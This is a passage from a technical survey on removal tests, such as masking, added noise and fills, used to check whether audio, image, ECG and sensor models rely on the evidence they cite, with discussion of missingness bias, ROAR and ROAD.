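Because a weak edit can leave so much information intact, it helps to repeat a test at several strengths, or doses, and plot the effect against the dose as a dose-response curve. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured these curves for Qwen2.5-Omni and a version of Audio Flamingo 3 trained to reason. They asked both models to reason step by step about recordings from three sets of multiple-choice questions. SAKURA has questions about animals, languages, and speakers' gender and emotion, while MMAU and MMAR cover speech, music and environmental sounds more broadly.

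One experiment added white noise to the whole recording at 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20 dB. Another silenced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the recording, in chunks spread over its length. Both experiments compared each new answer with the answer to the clean recording. A separate language model also rated how closely the two reasoning chains agreed, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (same meaning).

With added noise, both models' answers and reasoning stayed fairly stable down to 0 dB, then changed greatly at −10 and −20 dB. With masking, they stayed stable until 60% of the recording was silent, then deteriorated sharply. The table gives the similarity of the reasoning at the mildest and strongest levels for SAKURA's animal questions and for MMAU.

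| Edit | Audio Flamingo 3, animals | Qwen2.5-Omni, animals | Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% silent | 4.60 | 4.68 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| 100% silent | 3.01 | 2.35 | 3.65 | 3.39 |
| Noise at 20 dB | 4.41 | 4.58 | 4.44 | 4.33 |
| Noise at −20 dB | 2.89 | 2.45 | 3.57 | 3.22 |

A high score under total silence is a bad sign, because it means the model reasons much as it did about the real recording despite having nothing to hear. Mousavi and colleagues found that Audio Flamingo 3 often reasoned about absent sounds, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni frequently reported that it could hear nothing. They consider Qwen2.5-Omni more grounded. The scores on the animal questions support this, but on MMAU the models are only 0.26 apart, and on the gender questions Qwen2.5-Omni scored slightly higher. The score also measures invented sounds only indirectly, because two reasoning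 chains can be similar just from discussing the same question and options.

*AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, counted how often models chose an option when they were also free to decline. When the audio was completely silent, Audio Flamingo 3 chose an option for every question in all three sets. Qwen2.5-Omni did so for 73% of the MMAU questions and 36% of the MMAR questions.

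Mousavi, Jain and colleagues also silenced either the speech or the background sounds in recordings that contained both, using questions that require both. A language model judged the answers and whether the reasoning drew on speech, background sounds or both. The models shifted towards whichever kind of sound was left, but either mask moved their answers further from the reference answers. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on speech.

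Masking the background hurt the answers more than masking the speech, which may suggest that the background mattered more. Mousavi and colleagues think this is probably because the models can more easily invent details from speech than infer them from background sounds. That is possible, but it can't be confirmed from the scores alone. There was also no matched control, so one mask may have removed more sound than the other.

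### Why a mild dose proves little

The models' answers probably stayed stable at mild doses because the evidence survived them. If the models were ignoring the recording, their curves would stay flat all the way to silence, but the curves drop steeply.

*AnchorPrompt* silences random 100-millisecond chunks of audio. A one-second bark fills about ten of them. If each chunk independently has a 60% chance of being silenced, an average of four of the ten remain, and the chance that the whole bark disappears is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. That chance rises to 11% at 80% masking and to 100% at full masking. A model that depends entirely on the bark could therefore have a curve that stays nearly flat over much of the masking range and then drops. At 60% masking, a click that fits into one chunk has a 60% chance of being removed, while at least part of the bark almost always remains.

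People can usually still follow speech in noise at 0 dB, and even noise at −20 dB may not hide everything. White noise spreads its power over all frequencies, while a steady whistle has its power at one. Suppose a spectrogram divides the sound into 200 equal bands. At −20 dB, the whistle has 1/100 of the noise's total power, but its band contains only 1/200 of the noise, so the whistle has twice the noise's power in that band. *AnchorPrompt* accordingly treats a correct answer at −20 dB as highly unlikely but not necessarily impossible.

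An answer can also stay the same because the model's score was far from the decision threshold. In the linear example, the score depends only on x, yet additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 flips the answer just 2% of the time.

"Stable" is also a relative term. *AnchorPrompt* pools the results for 40% and 60% masking, both within the stable range of the earlier study. Under its multiple-choice prompt, Qwen2.5-Omni kept its original response on 80% of the MMAU questions but on only 65% of the MMAR questions, where its accuracy fell from 54% to 40%. Both models have the same names as in the earlier study, so the difference probably comes from the prompt and how the results are grouped. Even when a curve looks flat, a fair number of answers may have changed.

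### ECGs and other sensor signals

*ELF* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran blind tests on a model that answers questions about electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The model gave exactly the right answer 58.6% of the time with the real ECG, 37.8% with random noise in its place, 39.8% with zeros, and 39.9% with only the question.

The drop of about 20 points shows that the model uses the ECG. The remaining 38–40% is its accuracy from the question alone. Han and colleagues add that these results don't establish that the model understands ECGs. A model that had picked up some crude feature of the signal would lose accuracy in the same way.

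*Lotus* (2026) tests a small model that classifies people's activities and sleep stages from sensor data. The test shuffles the signal, replaces it with noise or sets it to zero. On the sleep data, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 45.2% under all three edits, almost exactly what the model would score by always naming the most common stage. On the activity data, it fell from 58.4% to between 26.5% and 32.2%, while always naming the most common activity would score 28.3%. Shuffling did about as much damage as zeros, even though it keeps real recorded values in the input.

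An edit can leave part of the evidence intact, as happened with the robot data in *FactoryBench* (2026). *FactoryBench* replaced all but the first value of each sensor with a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. It left the question, the answer options and the labels for the robot's task phase and fault unchanged. On questions about what would have happened in a different scenario, all four models lost 8 to 18 points on a scale where guessing scores zero. On the simplest questions, about the robot's normal state, their scores barely changed or rose slightly.

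*FactoryBench* attributes the unchanged scores partly to the labels that remained in the input, along with the wording of the questions and options. But even with the real data, three of the four models had scored below chance on these questions, and the fourth, GPT-5.1, had scored only 2.8. The scores had almost no room to fall, so the test could hardly have shown dependence on the sensor values even if all the labels had been removed.

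The random walk also introduced what looked like evidence of faults. When asked to diagnose faults from the real signal, GPT-5.1 had earned nearly all its points by correctly reporting that healthy robots had no fault. When the random walk replaced that signal, GPT-5.1 wrongly reported faults in the same robots, and its score fell from 7.6% to zero. Its answers did depend on the signal, but they changed because the new evidence was misleading, not because evidence was missing.

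## Choosing between masking and noise

An edit in a removal test must remove the information in the cited part while keeping the input similar to those the model was trained on. If the edited input is out-of-distribution (unlike the training inputs), the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence.

Removing the evidence conflicts with keeping the input similar to the training data. In a photo of bananas in a kitchen, a little noise leaves the photo looking ordinary but also leaves the yellow visible. A black rectangle removes the yellow, but few training photos contain black rectangles. The most familiar replacement would be whatever usually appears in that spot, and if the spot is in a fruit bowl, that may well be bananas.

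### How the fill changes the result

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) measured how well common fills meet the two demands. The paper studied attribution methods, which score every pixel of a picture by its importance to a classifier's decision. Researchers often compare these methods using a deletion score. They replace the pixels with a fill, starting with those the method ranks highest, and record the classifier's score for the class at each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these scores, and a low value means the top-ranked pixels mattered.

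Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with more than 2,000 photos. They tried eleven fills: zero, a random colour, the dataset's average and median colours, the picture's average colour, two kinds of replacement noise, two ways of shuffling pixels, and two ways of scrambling the picture's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill. It was also unstable for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. They warn that someone could pick a fill to make a particular method look good.

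Even for linear models, the choice between masking and noise changes which attribution methods perform best. Picard and colleagues state two propositions about models whose score is a constant plus the sum of each input xᵢ times its weight wᵢ. Setting an input to zero removes its term, wᵢxᵢ, so the best ranking under a zero fill orders the inputs by wᵢxᵢ. Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion all produce this ranking. Adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the score by 0.5wᵢ on average, whatever the value of xᵢ. The best ranking then depends only on the weights, and according to the proposition for this case, the best methods are Saliency and SmoothGrad, which rank inputs by weight.

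For example, suppose the score is x₁ + 3x₂, with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 10, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3. Adding noise with an average magnitude of 0.5 changes the score by 0.5 on average when added to x₁ and by 1.5 when added to x₂. So x₁ matters more under the zero fill, and x₂ under added noise. Both results are correct, because the zero fill measures how much an input's current value contributes to the score, while added noise measures how much the score moves when that value changes slightly.

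The second proof seems to have its order reversed. Adding noise between 0 and 1 can only raise an input, so it lowers the score only where the weight is negative. Starting with the most negative weights therefore gives the lowest deletion score, whereas Saliency starts with the largest. The main point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights. If the noise were centred on zero, as in the earlier linear example, the average score wouldn't change and every order would do equally well. The proposition also can't directly explain the rankings on ResNet50, where noise replaced the pixels instead of being added to them.

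### No fill met both demands

Picard and colleagues then measured each demand separately. They measured removal by how far the classifier's raw class scores fell as the fill spread over the picture, and familiarity by the distance between the edited picture and the nearest training picture in the network's internal representation. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also took the picture further from the training data, and none did well on both measures. The two measures may not be fully independent, though, since class scores could fall partly because a picture is unfamiliar.

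The network was also tested on pictures made entirely of one fill. If the fill gave the network no information, all classes should have received about the same score. Instead, for most of the fills tested, the network predicted some class with high confidence. A fill that looks empty to a person can therefore count as evidence for a model.

Inpainting looks more natural, but it can fail. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If we remove the snow and have an image generator fill the hole, the generator paints more snow. If we remove the dog, the generator may paint snow there too, which gives the classifier more of the cue it relies on. Inpainting works only if the model ignores the surroundings, and the experimenter can't assume this while testing what the model uses.

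The paper proposes a fill made for one particular network. The method adjusts a picture until the network's second-to-last layer outputs only zeros, so the final layer gets no information from the picture. This fill removed information more effectively than the others while staying closer to the training data. However, it looks very different from one network to the next, and making it requires access to the network's internals. The equivalent for a model that writes free text about a video is also less clear.

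A result can be wrong even if it stays the same under every fill. Picard and colleagues also computed insertion scores, which start from a picture made entirely of the fill and restore the top-ranked pixels first. On ResNet50, the rankings based on insertion scores changed much less across fills than those based on deletion scores. But about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike the training data, while most of the deletion score came from pictures fairly similar to it. The insertion rankings may have agreed because they all largely measured how the network handles unfamiliar pictures.

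These experiments compare explanation methods, not the citations that a model writes. A citation test doesn't need to rank every pixel, and its matched control cancels some of the fill's side effects. But the gap between the cited region and the control can still depend on the fill. If one model has a 10-point gap with a black fill and another has a 5-point gap with noise, the results don't show which model depends more on its citations.

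### Black and noise when the model can answer "unknown"

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with both black masking and noise. Most of their experiments use POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a given object is in a picture. In one experiment, the models could also answer "unknown", and the table shows how often they did so on 300 questions. "No image" means an entirely black picture, because some of the models require a picture with each question.

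| Model | Original | 75% black | 75% noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 9% | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 5% | 81% | 0% |
| Molmo-7B | 1% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two edits removed different information, so the results don't show that Gemma and the largest Qwen model notice noise but not masking. The black edit covered the top half and the bottom-left quarter of the picture, and left the bottom-right quarter intact. A model could still see a spoon in that quarter and had no reason to answer "unknown". The noise edit mixed every pixel with noise, at 25% picture to 75% noise, so no part of the picture stayed clear.

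This doesn't mean that the noise removed more. When the models had to answer "yes" or "no", all seven were less accurate under 75% noise than under 75% black, but at 50%, six of the seven were more accurate under noise. Lan and colleagues also asked the models to describe pictures from another benchmark, AMBER, and measured how much of the labeled content the descriptions covered. All seven covered more under 75% noise than under 75% black, probably because noise leaves every object faintly visible while black hides many completely.

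Gemma's descriptions covered 46.6% of the content in the original pictures, 41.0% under 75% noise and 29.6% under 75% black. So it could apparently still describe most of what it described in the original pictures at a noise level where it answered "unknown" to most questions about objects. Those "unknown" answers may have been partly a reaction to how noisy the pictures looked, although the two benchmarks use different pictures and prompts, and some of the descriptions may contain lucky guesses.

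The results on black pictures support the same conclusion. These pictures contain no evidence, yet neither Gemma nor Qwen3-VL-32B ever answered "unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B always answered "no", which is arguably correct because a black picture doesn't show the object in question. Gemma answered "yes" 36% of the time whether or not the object had been in the original, as we would expect from guessing.

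Lan and colleagues conclude that current models have a limited ability to express uncertainty when evidence is missing. The results for most of the models support this, but for Gemma and Qwen3-VL-32B the conclusion depends on the edit. When the evidence is masked in black, these two models almost never admit that they can't tell, but under strong noise they usually do.

### Hiding an object and swapping it

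Lan and colleagues also took pictures that contained the object in question and edited just that object. They blacked it out along its outline, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had an image editor replace it with an unrelated object. The table shows how often each model still answered that the original object was there.

| Model | Original | Outline mask | Box | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
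| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

For every model, the box changed more answers than the outline mask did. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the silhouette and surroundings, which only the box hides. That is plausible, but the box also covers a larger area, and they didn't black out an equal area elsewhere for comparison.

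They also suggest that the surrounding scene may be enough for a model to keep answering "yes" after the outline mask has removed the object. The silhouette could explain these answers just as well, since "yes" is a sensible answer to whether a picture contains a spoon if it shows a spoon-shaped hole next to a fork. Only the swap makes "yes" clearly wrong, because the picture then shows something else in the object's place.

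The choice of edit also changes which model looks most dependent on the object. When a box covered the object, Qwen3-VL-8B kept saying "yes" more often than any other model. When a different object replaced it, Qwen3-VL-8B kept saying "yes" less often than four of the other five models tested. It seems to have relied on the scene when the object was hidden, but mostly changed its answer after the swap. LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" almost as often after the swap as it did with the box.

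Lan and colleagues also measured the margin between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". It averaged 4.56 for the original pictures, 2.20 under the outline mask, 1.14 under the box and 1.05 after the swap. At a margin of 4.56, "yes" is about 96 times as likely as "no", and at 2.20 it is about nine times as likely. The outline mask therefore removed much of the support for "yes" even though most answers stayed the same.

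### Choosing a fill inside the model

A fill can also replace the model's internal image tokens instead of the image's pixels. *Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a training method that rewards correct answers more if they depend on the relevant object. The method replaces the object's image tokens after the encoder has processed the picture, measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes, and compares that drop with matched controls.

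The experimenters compared three replacements: the mean of the neighbouring tokens, zeros and Gaussian noise. They measured how well each distinguished regions with evidence from those without it, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Averaged over two ways of measuring the effect, the mean fill scored 0.669, zeros 0.641 and noise 0.629. The mean fill scored highest on both measures, but zeros beat noise on only one. The differences are small and are reported without error bars, so the result is better evidence for the mean fill than for ranking zeros above noise.

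*Evidence-RL* explains the result by treating each token as the sum of a background part, which fits its surroundings, and an evidence part. Replacing a token with the mean of its neighbours removes the evidence but roughly preserves the background. Replacing it with zeros removes both, which disturbs the model more. The explanation is less convincing for noise, because the formula adds noise to an intact background, whereas the experiment replaced the whole token with noise. Replacement noise removes the background, as zeros do, and also adds random variation, so we would still expect it to do slightly worse than zeros.

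The mean fill may leave some of the evidence in place because the encoder has already mixed information between neighbouring patches. A fill can separate evidence from other regions well enough to have a high AUC without removing all the evidence.

### When any black patch has the same effect

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares ways to replace removed patches in medical images. Its model classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The paper uses deletion scores to compare several methods for highlighting important parts of a scan, with random patch removal as a control. The deletion score here is roughly the model's average confidence as patches are removed, so lower is better. The table shows the two best methods.

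| Replacement | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues report that the ranking of the methods depended on the replacement. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, which were very close under every replacement and had overlapping confidence intervals. The random control changed much more. Grad-CAM beat random order by 0.176 under attention masking but by only 0.008 under black replacement, so the test with black barely distinguished a good method from random order.

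Grad-CAM's score hardly depended on what replaced the removed patches. But when the replacement was black, removing random patches lowered the model's confidence almost as fast as removing the important ones. This black was ten standard deviations below the average, outside the range of any test scan. Filling patches with the darkest value in the same scan might look much the same to a person, but it left a difference of 0.153 between Grad-CAM and random order. Poolpol and colleagues think the extreme fills probably failed because they were so unlike the training data.

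They recommend attention masking, which keeps the removed patches out of the model's computation without putting anything strange in their place. Their study covers a single task and a model that was right only 57% of the time, and it doesn't test noise. It still gives a good reason to check how many answers the control edit changes before interpreting a small gap, because if the control edit already changes most answers, the evidence edit can't change many more.

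### Which operation suits which question

To test whether an answer needs the evidence at all, the experimenter should destroy the content with an edit such as a constant fill or replacement noise. For visible objects, a box with some space around the object is usually better than a mask along its outline. Additive noise tests how clear the evidence has to be. If a hospital wants to know whether a model would make the same diagnosis from a grainier X-ray, it should add noise at several levels instead of blacking out the shadow the model cites.

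For questions about whether something is present, masking with black or silence can itself be evidence of absence. After we silence a bark, "no" is the correct answer to "Does a dog bark?". A change from "yes" to "no" shows that the answer followed the recording, but not how the model would respond if it couldn't tell. Replacing the evidence with noise is less likely to suggest that the scene is empty. It also helps to offer "unknown" as an answer and to count changes to "no" and to "unknown" separately.

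Blurring can be a good compromise when a question depends on fine detail, such as small print. A blurred region looks more like part of an ordinary photo than a blacked-out one does. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a test that blurs the object named in the question, after widening its outline by four pixels to avoid a sharp edge.

An experimenter with access to the model's internals can also mask attention to the evidence or replace it with a mean of neighbouring tokens. Attention masking works best inside the encoder, as in the MRI study, before information from the evidence has spread to other tokens.

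### Matching the amount of information removed

Two edits with the same percentage don't necessarily remove the same amount of information. Lan and colleagues also deleted 75% of the image tokens at random, and the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B on POPE fell by only about 3 points. Blacking out 75% of the picture lowered each model's accuracy by 18 points, and mixing in 75% noise lowered LLaVA's by 22 points and Qwen's by 30. Randomly deleted tokens are spread over the whole picture, and their neighbours may still contain some of the lost information.

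The simplest way to compare masking with noise fairly is to fill the same box with black in one version and with replacement noise in the other. Both fills remove everything inside the box, so any difference in the results comes from how the model reacts to the fill. Lan and colleagues could have made this comparison by filling the same three quarters of each picture with noise.

Additive noise is harder to match because part of the signal always remains. The experimenter can cut out the cited region and add noise until a separate recognition program identifies what it shows no better than it would from a black region. It is safer to train this program on noisy pictures. A program trained only on clean pictures might fail while the information is still there, and the experimenter would then stop at too low a noise level. The matched control must get the same level of noise.

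### Calibrating on known evidence

Before testing a model's citations, the experimenter should try the edit on questions where the location of the evidence is known. Without this step, a small accuracy gap could mean either that the answers don't depend on the citations or that the edit doesn't work. *Look at Where You Think* tested masks over known evidence on V\*, a benchmark whose questions concern a single small object, and found that accuracy was 38.7 points lower when the mask covered the evidence than when it covered an equal area elsewhere. If the same mask produced a gap of 2 points for the model's own citations on similar questions, an ineffective mask would be an unlikely explanation.

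The calibration questions must resemble the test questions. On TreeBench, the other benchmark in that study, the difference was only 12.6 points with the same model and the same kind of mask. An experimenter who calibrated on V\* and then tested citations on TreeBench would expect far too large a difference.

A test can also be checked on cases where it should find no effect. *Evidence-RL* repeated its test on blank pictures, where no region contains evidence. In 63.4% of counting questions about real pictures, replacing the relevant region affected the answer more than replacing random regions did. With blank pictures, this fell to 40.4%. If the figure had stayed above half, the test would have been responding to something other than the picture's content, such as the position of the box.

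Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy propose a check that uses a second model, trained to answer the same questions without writing reasoning chains or citations. They mask the regions the first model cited and expect the second model's gap to be about zero. A gap near zero is reassuring, but a larger one is ambiguous, because the mask might be disruptive or the first model might have cited something any model needs to answer the question.

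### Reporting more than one operation

No fill clearly meets both demands unless the model is retrained on edited inputs, so it is best to use at least two operations that are likely to fail in different ways. For pictures, black and replacement noise are a sensible pair. Pairing black with dark grey makes little sense, because a model that treats black as a sign that the object is absent may well treat dark grey the same way.

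The experimenter should report the flip rates under the evidence edit and the control for each operation, as in this invented example.

| Operation | Flip rate, cited evidence | Flip rate, control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 4% | 14 points |
| Replacement noise | 31% | 26% | 5 points |

Noise flipped more answers than the black mask, but most of those answers also flipped when the noise covered an uncited part. This suggests that the noise disrupted the model in general, so the black mask is the better test here. If both methods had flipped equally few answers when covering an uncited part, but different numbers when covering the cited part, the experimenter would need to look at the answers. For example, the black mask might have turned many answers from "yes" to "no" by making objects seem absent.

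*When Evidence Vanishes* averages its results on one set of medical questions over six image edits: blank, grey, noise, blur, shuffled blocks and a swapped image. This is a good way to check that a finding isn't specific to blank pictures. But an average can hide differences between operations. In the invented example it would be 9.5 points, which describes neither operation well, so the separate results should appear next to the average. The experimenter should also choose the operations before seeing the results, because it would otherwise be easy to keep the one with the most convenient gap.

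## When the edit itself changes the answer

A removal test assumes that the edit changes nothing else that affects the answer. There are three ways an edit can change an answer even though the model has lost no relevant evidence.

An edit may change a model's answer because the edited input is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photos with the same kind of edit reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the photos, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

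The model may also treat the fill as content. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches in a photo of a flatworm, and a classifier labeled the result a crossword puzzle, which the scattered black squares resemble.

The shape or position of the mask can carry information. Suppose we ask a model whether the cat in a photo is on the left or the right, and the cat is on the left. If we cover the cat with a black box, the model can use the box as a hint and answer "left" without seeing the cat. A control box on the right may lead the model to answer "right" even though the cat is fully visible.

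### Missingness bias in image classifiers

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for the distortion caused by whatever replaces the missing part of an input. They compared two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and can't process an image with missing pixels, so they blacked out patches instead. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each 16-by-16-pixel patch into a token, so they could drop tokens without replacing them.

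When half of each photo was blacked out, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its answers changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the photo was black, the new answers were mostly unrelated to what was still visible. ViT-S usually kept its answer or moved to a related one, such as "sea slug" for a photo of a flatworm.

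Comparing ResNet-50 with blacked-out patches to ViT-S with dropped tokens changes both the network and the edit. Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out patches. The bias was much smaller than for ResNet-50 but larger than with dropped tokens, so both the network and the edit contributed to the difference. Blacking out patches is closer to a citation test on a commercial model, where an outsider can paint over pixels but can't drop tokens.

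Filling the patches with the average colour, a random colour for each photo or a random colour for each pixel gave ResNet-50 about the same bias as black. Blurring reduced the bias, but the blurred photos were still roughly recognizable. Very large patches also reduced it, which suggests that a single box over a cited object is less disruptive than dozens of small black squares.

The bias also distorts explanations that rely on removing parts of an image. LIME computes its scores from the model's answers on many masked versions of the same photo, so any distortion in those answers affects the scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches agreed between colours only slightly more than randomly chosen patches would.

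They then removed the top-ranked patches to see whether the answer changed. For ResNet-50, it made little difference whether the ranking came from its own LIME explanation, another network's, or chance. For ViT-S, removing patches in the order given by its own explanation changed the answers fastest. If a model that cites its evidence reacted to masks as ResNet-50 did, masking the cited part would flip about as many answers as masking the control, even if the citations were perfect.

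### Newer models

Vision transformers can still have a strong missingness bias when the experimenter paints over pixels. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible.

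To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

bias = Σ q(class) × log (q(class) / p(class))

Here p is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to a class, and q is the same share for masked inputs. If the model classifies half of the clean scans and 90% of the masked ones as healthy, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The bias is zero when the shares are the same.

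This measure counts every shift as bias, including justified ones. Masking random patches sometimes hides the tumor, and "healthy" is then a sensible answer. To address this, Sridhar and colleagues repeated the test without masking the central patches, where the tumor is most likely to be, and the shift towards "healthy" persisted.

They also tested a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a model for tables of medical data, but no model that takes both images and text. The evidence for current multimodal models is indirect. The control masks in *Look at Where You Think* barely reduced accuracy, and masking the cited boxes on NExT-QA flipped few correct answers, so a small black box doesn't seem to disrupt these models much. Heavier edits may disrupt them more, since Gemma-3-12B answered "unknown" to most questions under strong noise.

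### Retraining on edited inputs

One remedy is to train the model on edited inputs so that the edit is familiar. In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", Hooker and colleagues replace the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest with an average colour, in both the training and the test photos. They then train new networks from scratch on the edited photos and measure their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means that the method found more important pixels. Because retraining results vary by chance, they repeat the retraining five times for each method and level of removal.

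The drawback is that the retrained network isn't the one whose explanation Hooker and colleagues set out to test. They acknowledge this, but argue that if the retrained network does worse, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it does just as well, the pixels may have been useless, or the same information may have been available elsewhere in the image.

Hooker and colleagues show how much changing the model by retraining it can matter. They made artificial data with sixteen features, all of which contain a strong random disturbance. Only four also contain a weak signal that determines the label. When they removed the other twelve features first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all twelve were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR, since removing uninformative features shouldn't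 reduce accuracy.

But the original model almost certainly used those twelve features. Suppose one microphone records a voice and a loud hum, while a second records only the hum. A model can recover the voice by subtracting the second recording from the first. Without the second recording, it can't remove the hum, so it depends on a recording that contains no voice. Similarly, the linear model could use the twelve features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. A retrained model can learn to cancel the disturbance using only those four. ROAR therefore shows which features a new model can do without, and the original model may still have used them.

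Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question the usual way of stating the problem. They argue that when a particular trained model's confidence falls after someone replaces part of its input, the replacement is undoubtedly the cause. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

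Their own objection is that the result depends on things nobody meant to measure. Suppose we train a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then test it by replacing each word with a mask token. Every input is now the same token, which the model never saw in training, so its answer depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. If the model gives "superb" a 95% probability of being positive and the mask token 50%, the word seems to account for 45 points. With different starting weights, the mask token might get 90%, and the word would seem to account for only 5.

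Hase and colleagues are right that the replacement caused the whole drop, but a citation test has to separate the effect of removing the evidence from the effect of what replaced it. A matched control can help separate these effects on the original model, so there is no need to imagine a different model.

One remedy is to train the model on edited inputs from the start. Each text appears twice in its training batch, once in full and once with only a random 5–50% of its tokens, both with the same label. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but the models became much more robust to missing tokens.

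This avoids ROAR's main drawback if the model people use was itself trained this way. But only the developer can do that, and someone who fine-tunes a copy of a finished model is again testing a different model. The training may also change what the model depends on. The edited texts keep their labels even when the deciding words are gone, so the model is trained to guess from the remaining words.

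Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and correct its output. Their method, MCal, replaces the vector z of class scores for a masked input with Wz + b. They fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction agrees as closely as possible with the model's prediction for the unmasked input. With two classes, they fit only six numbers.

MCal takes little compute, but it doesn't suit citation tests well. It is trained to recover the original prediction even when a mask hides the evidence, so it may remove part of the effect that a citation test measures. It also requires a fixed set of classes, whereas many models that cite evidence write free text.

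### Masks that give away the answer

Retraining also lets a network learn from the masks themselves. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier that saw only masks marking the pixels an attribution method had ranked highest in each photo. The photos came from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With one method's masks, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full photos. The masks probably traced the outlines of the objects.

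Rong and colleagues describe this leakage with mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the edited picture. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the edited picture gives about the class. The first term on the right is what the picture adds for someone who already knows the mask. The second is the information the mask alone gives, and the third is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the edited picture.

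In the cat example, the class is "left" or "right". If both are equally likely, the side carries 1 bit of information. Suppose a black box covers the cat and the rest of the photo gives no clue. The first term is then 0, the second is 1, and the third is 0 because the box is visible. The edited photo still reveals the full bit, although the cat is gone. If the fill blended in so well that nobody could find it, the third term would be 1 and the photo would reveal nothing about the class.

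A model that has not been retrained on masked inputs can use a mask as a clue only if it has already learned to interpret the mask's shape or position. Leakage is therefore probably weaker in a citation test than in ROAR, which retrains the model on masked inputs, but a mask that follows a cat's outline can still reveal that the image shows a cat.

Rong and colleagues propose ROAD, short for "remove and debias", which makes the edit harder to detect. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, the method solves for their values together, then adds a little noise.

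To check ROAD, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings should broadly agree. Their correlation was 0.01 with a fixed fill and no retraining, and 0.58 with ROAD. ROAD's rankings were also very similar with and without retraining, so it skips the retraining, which saves about 99% of the computing time.

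ROAD works less well for a large box because it can only fill the box using the pixels around its edges. The fill spreads their colours inwards as a smooth patch that a model could easily detect. If part of a banana sticks out of the box, the fill also restores some of the yellow inside it.

ROAR and ROAD also favour compact masks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed the maps that attribution methods produce without using the picture or the network, so the smoothing couldn't add information about the network. One kind of smoothing still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78.

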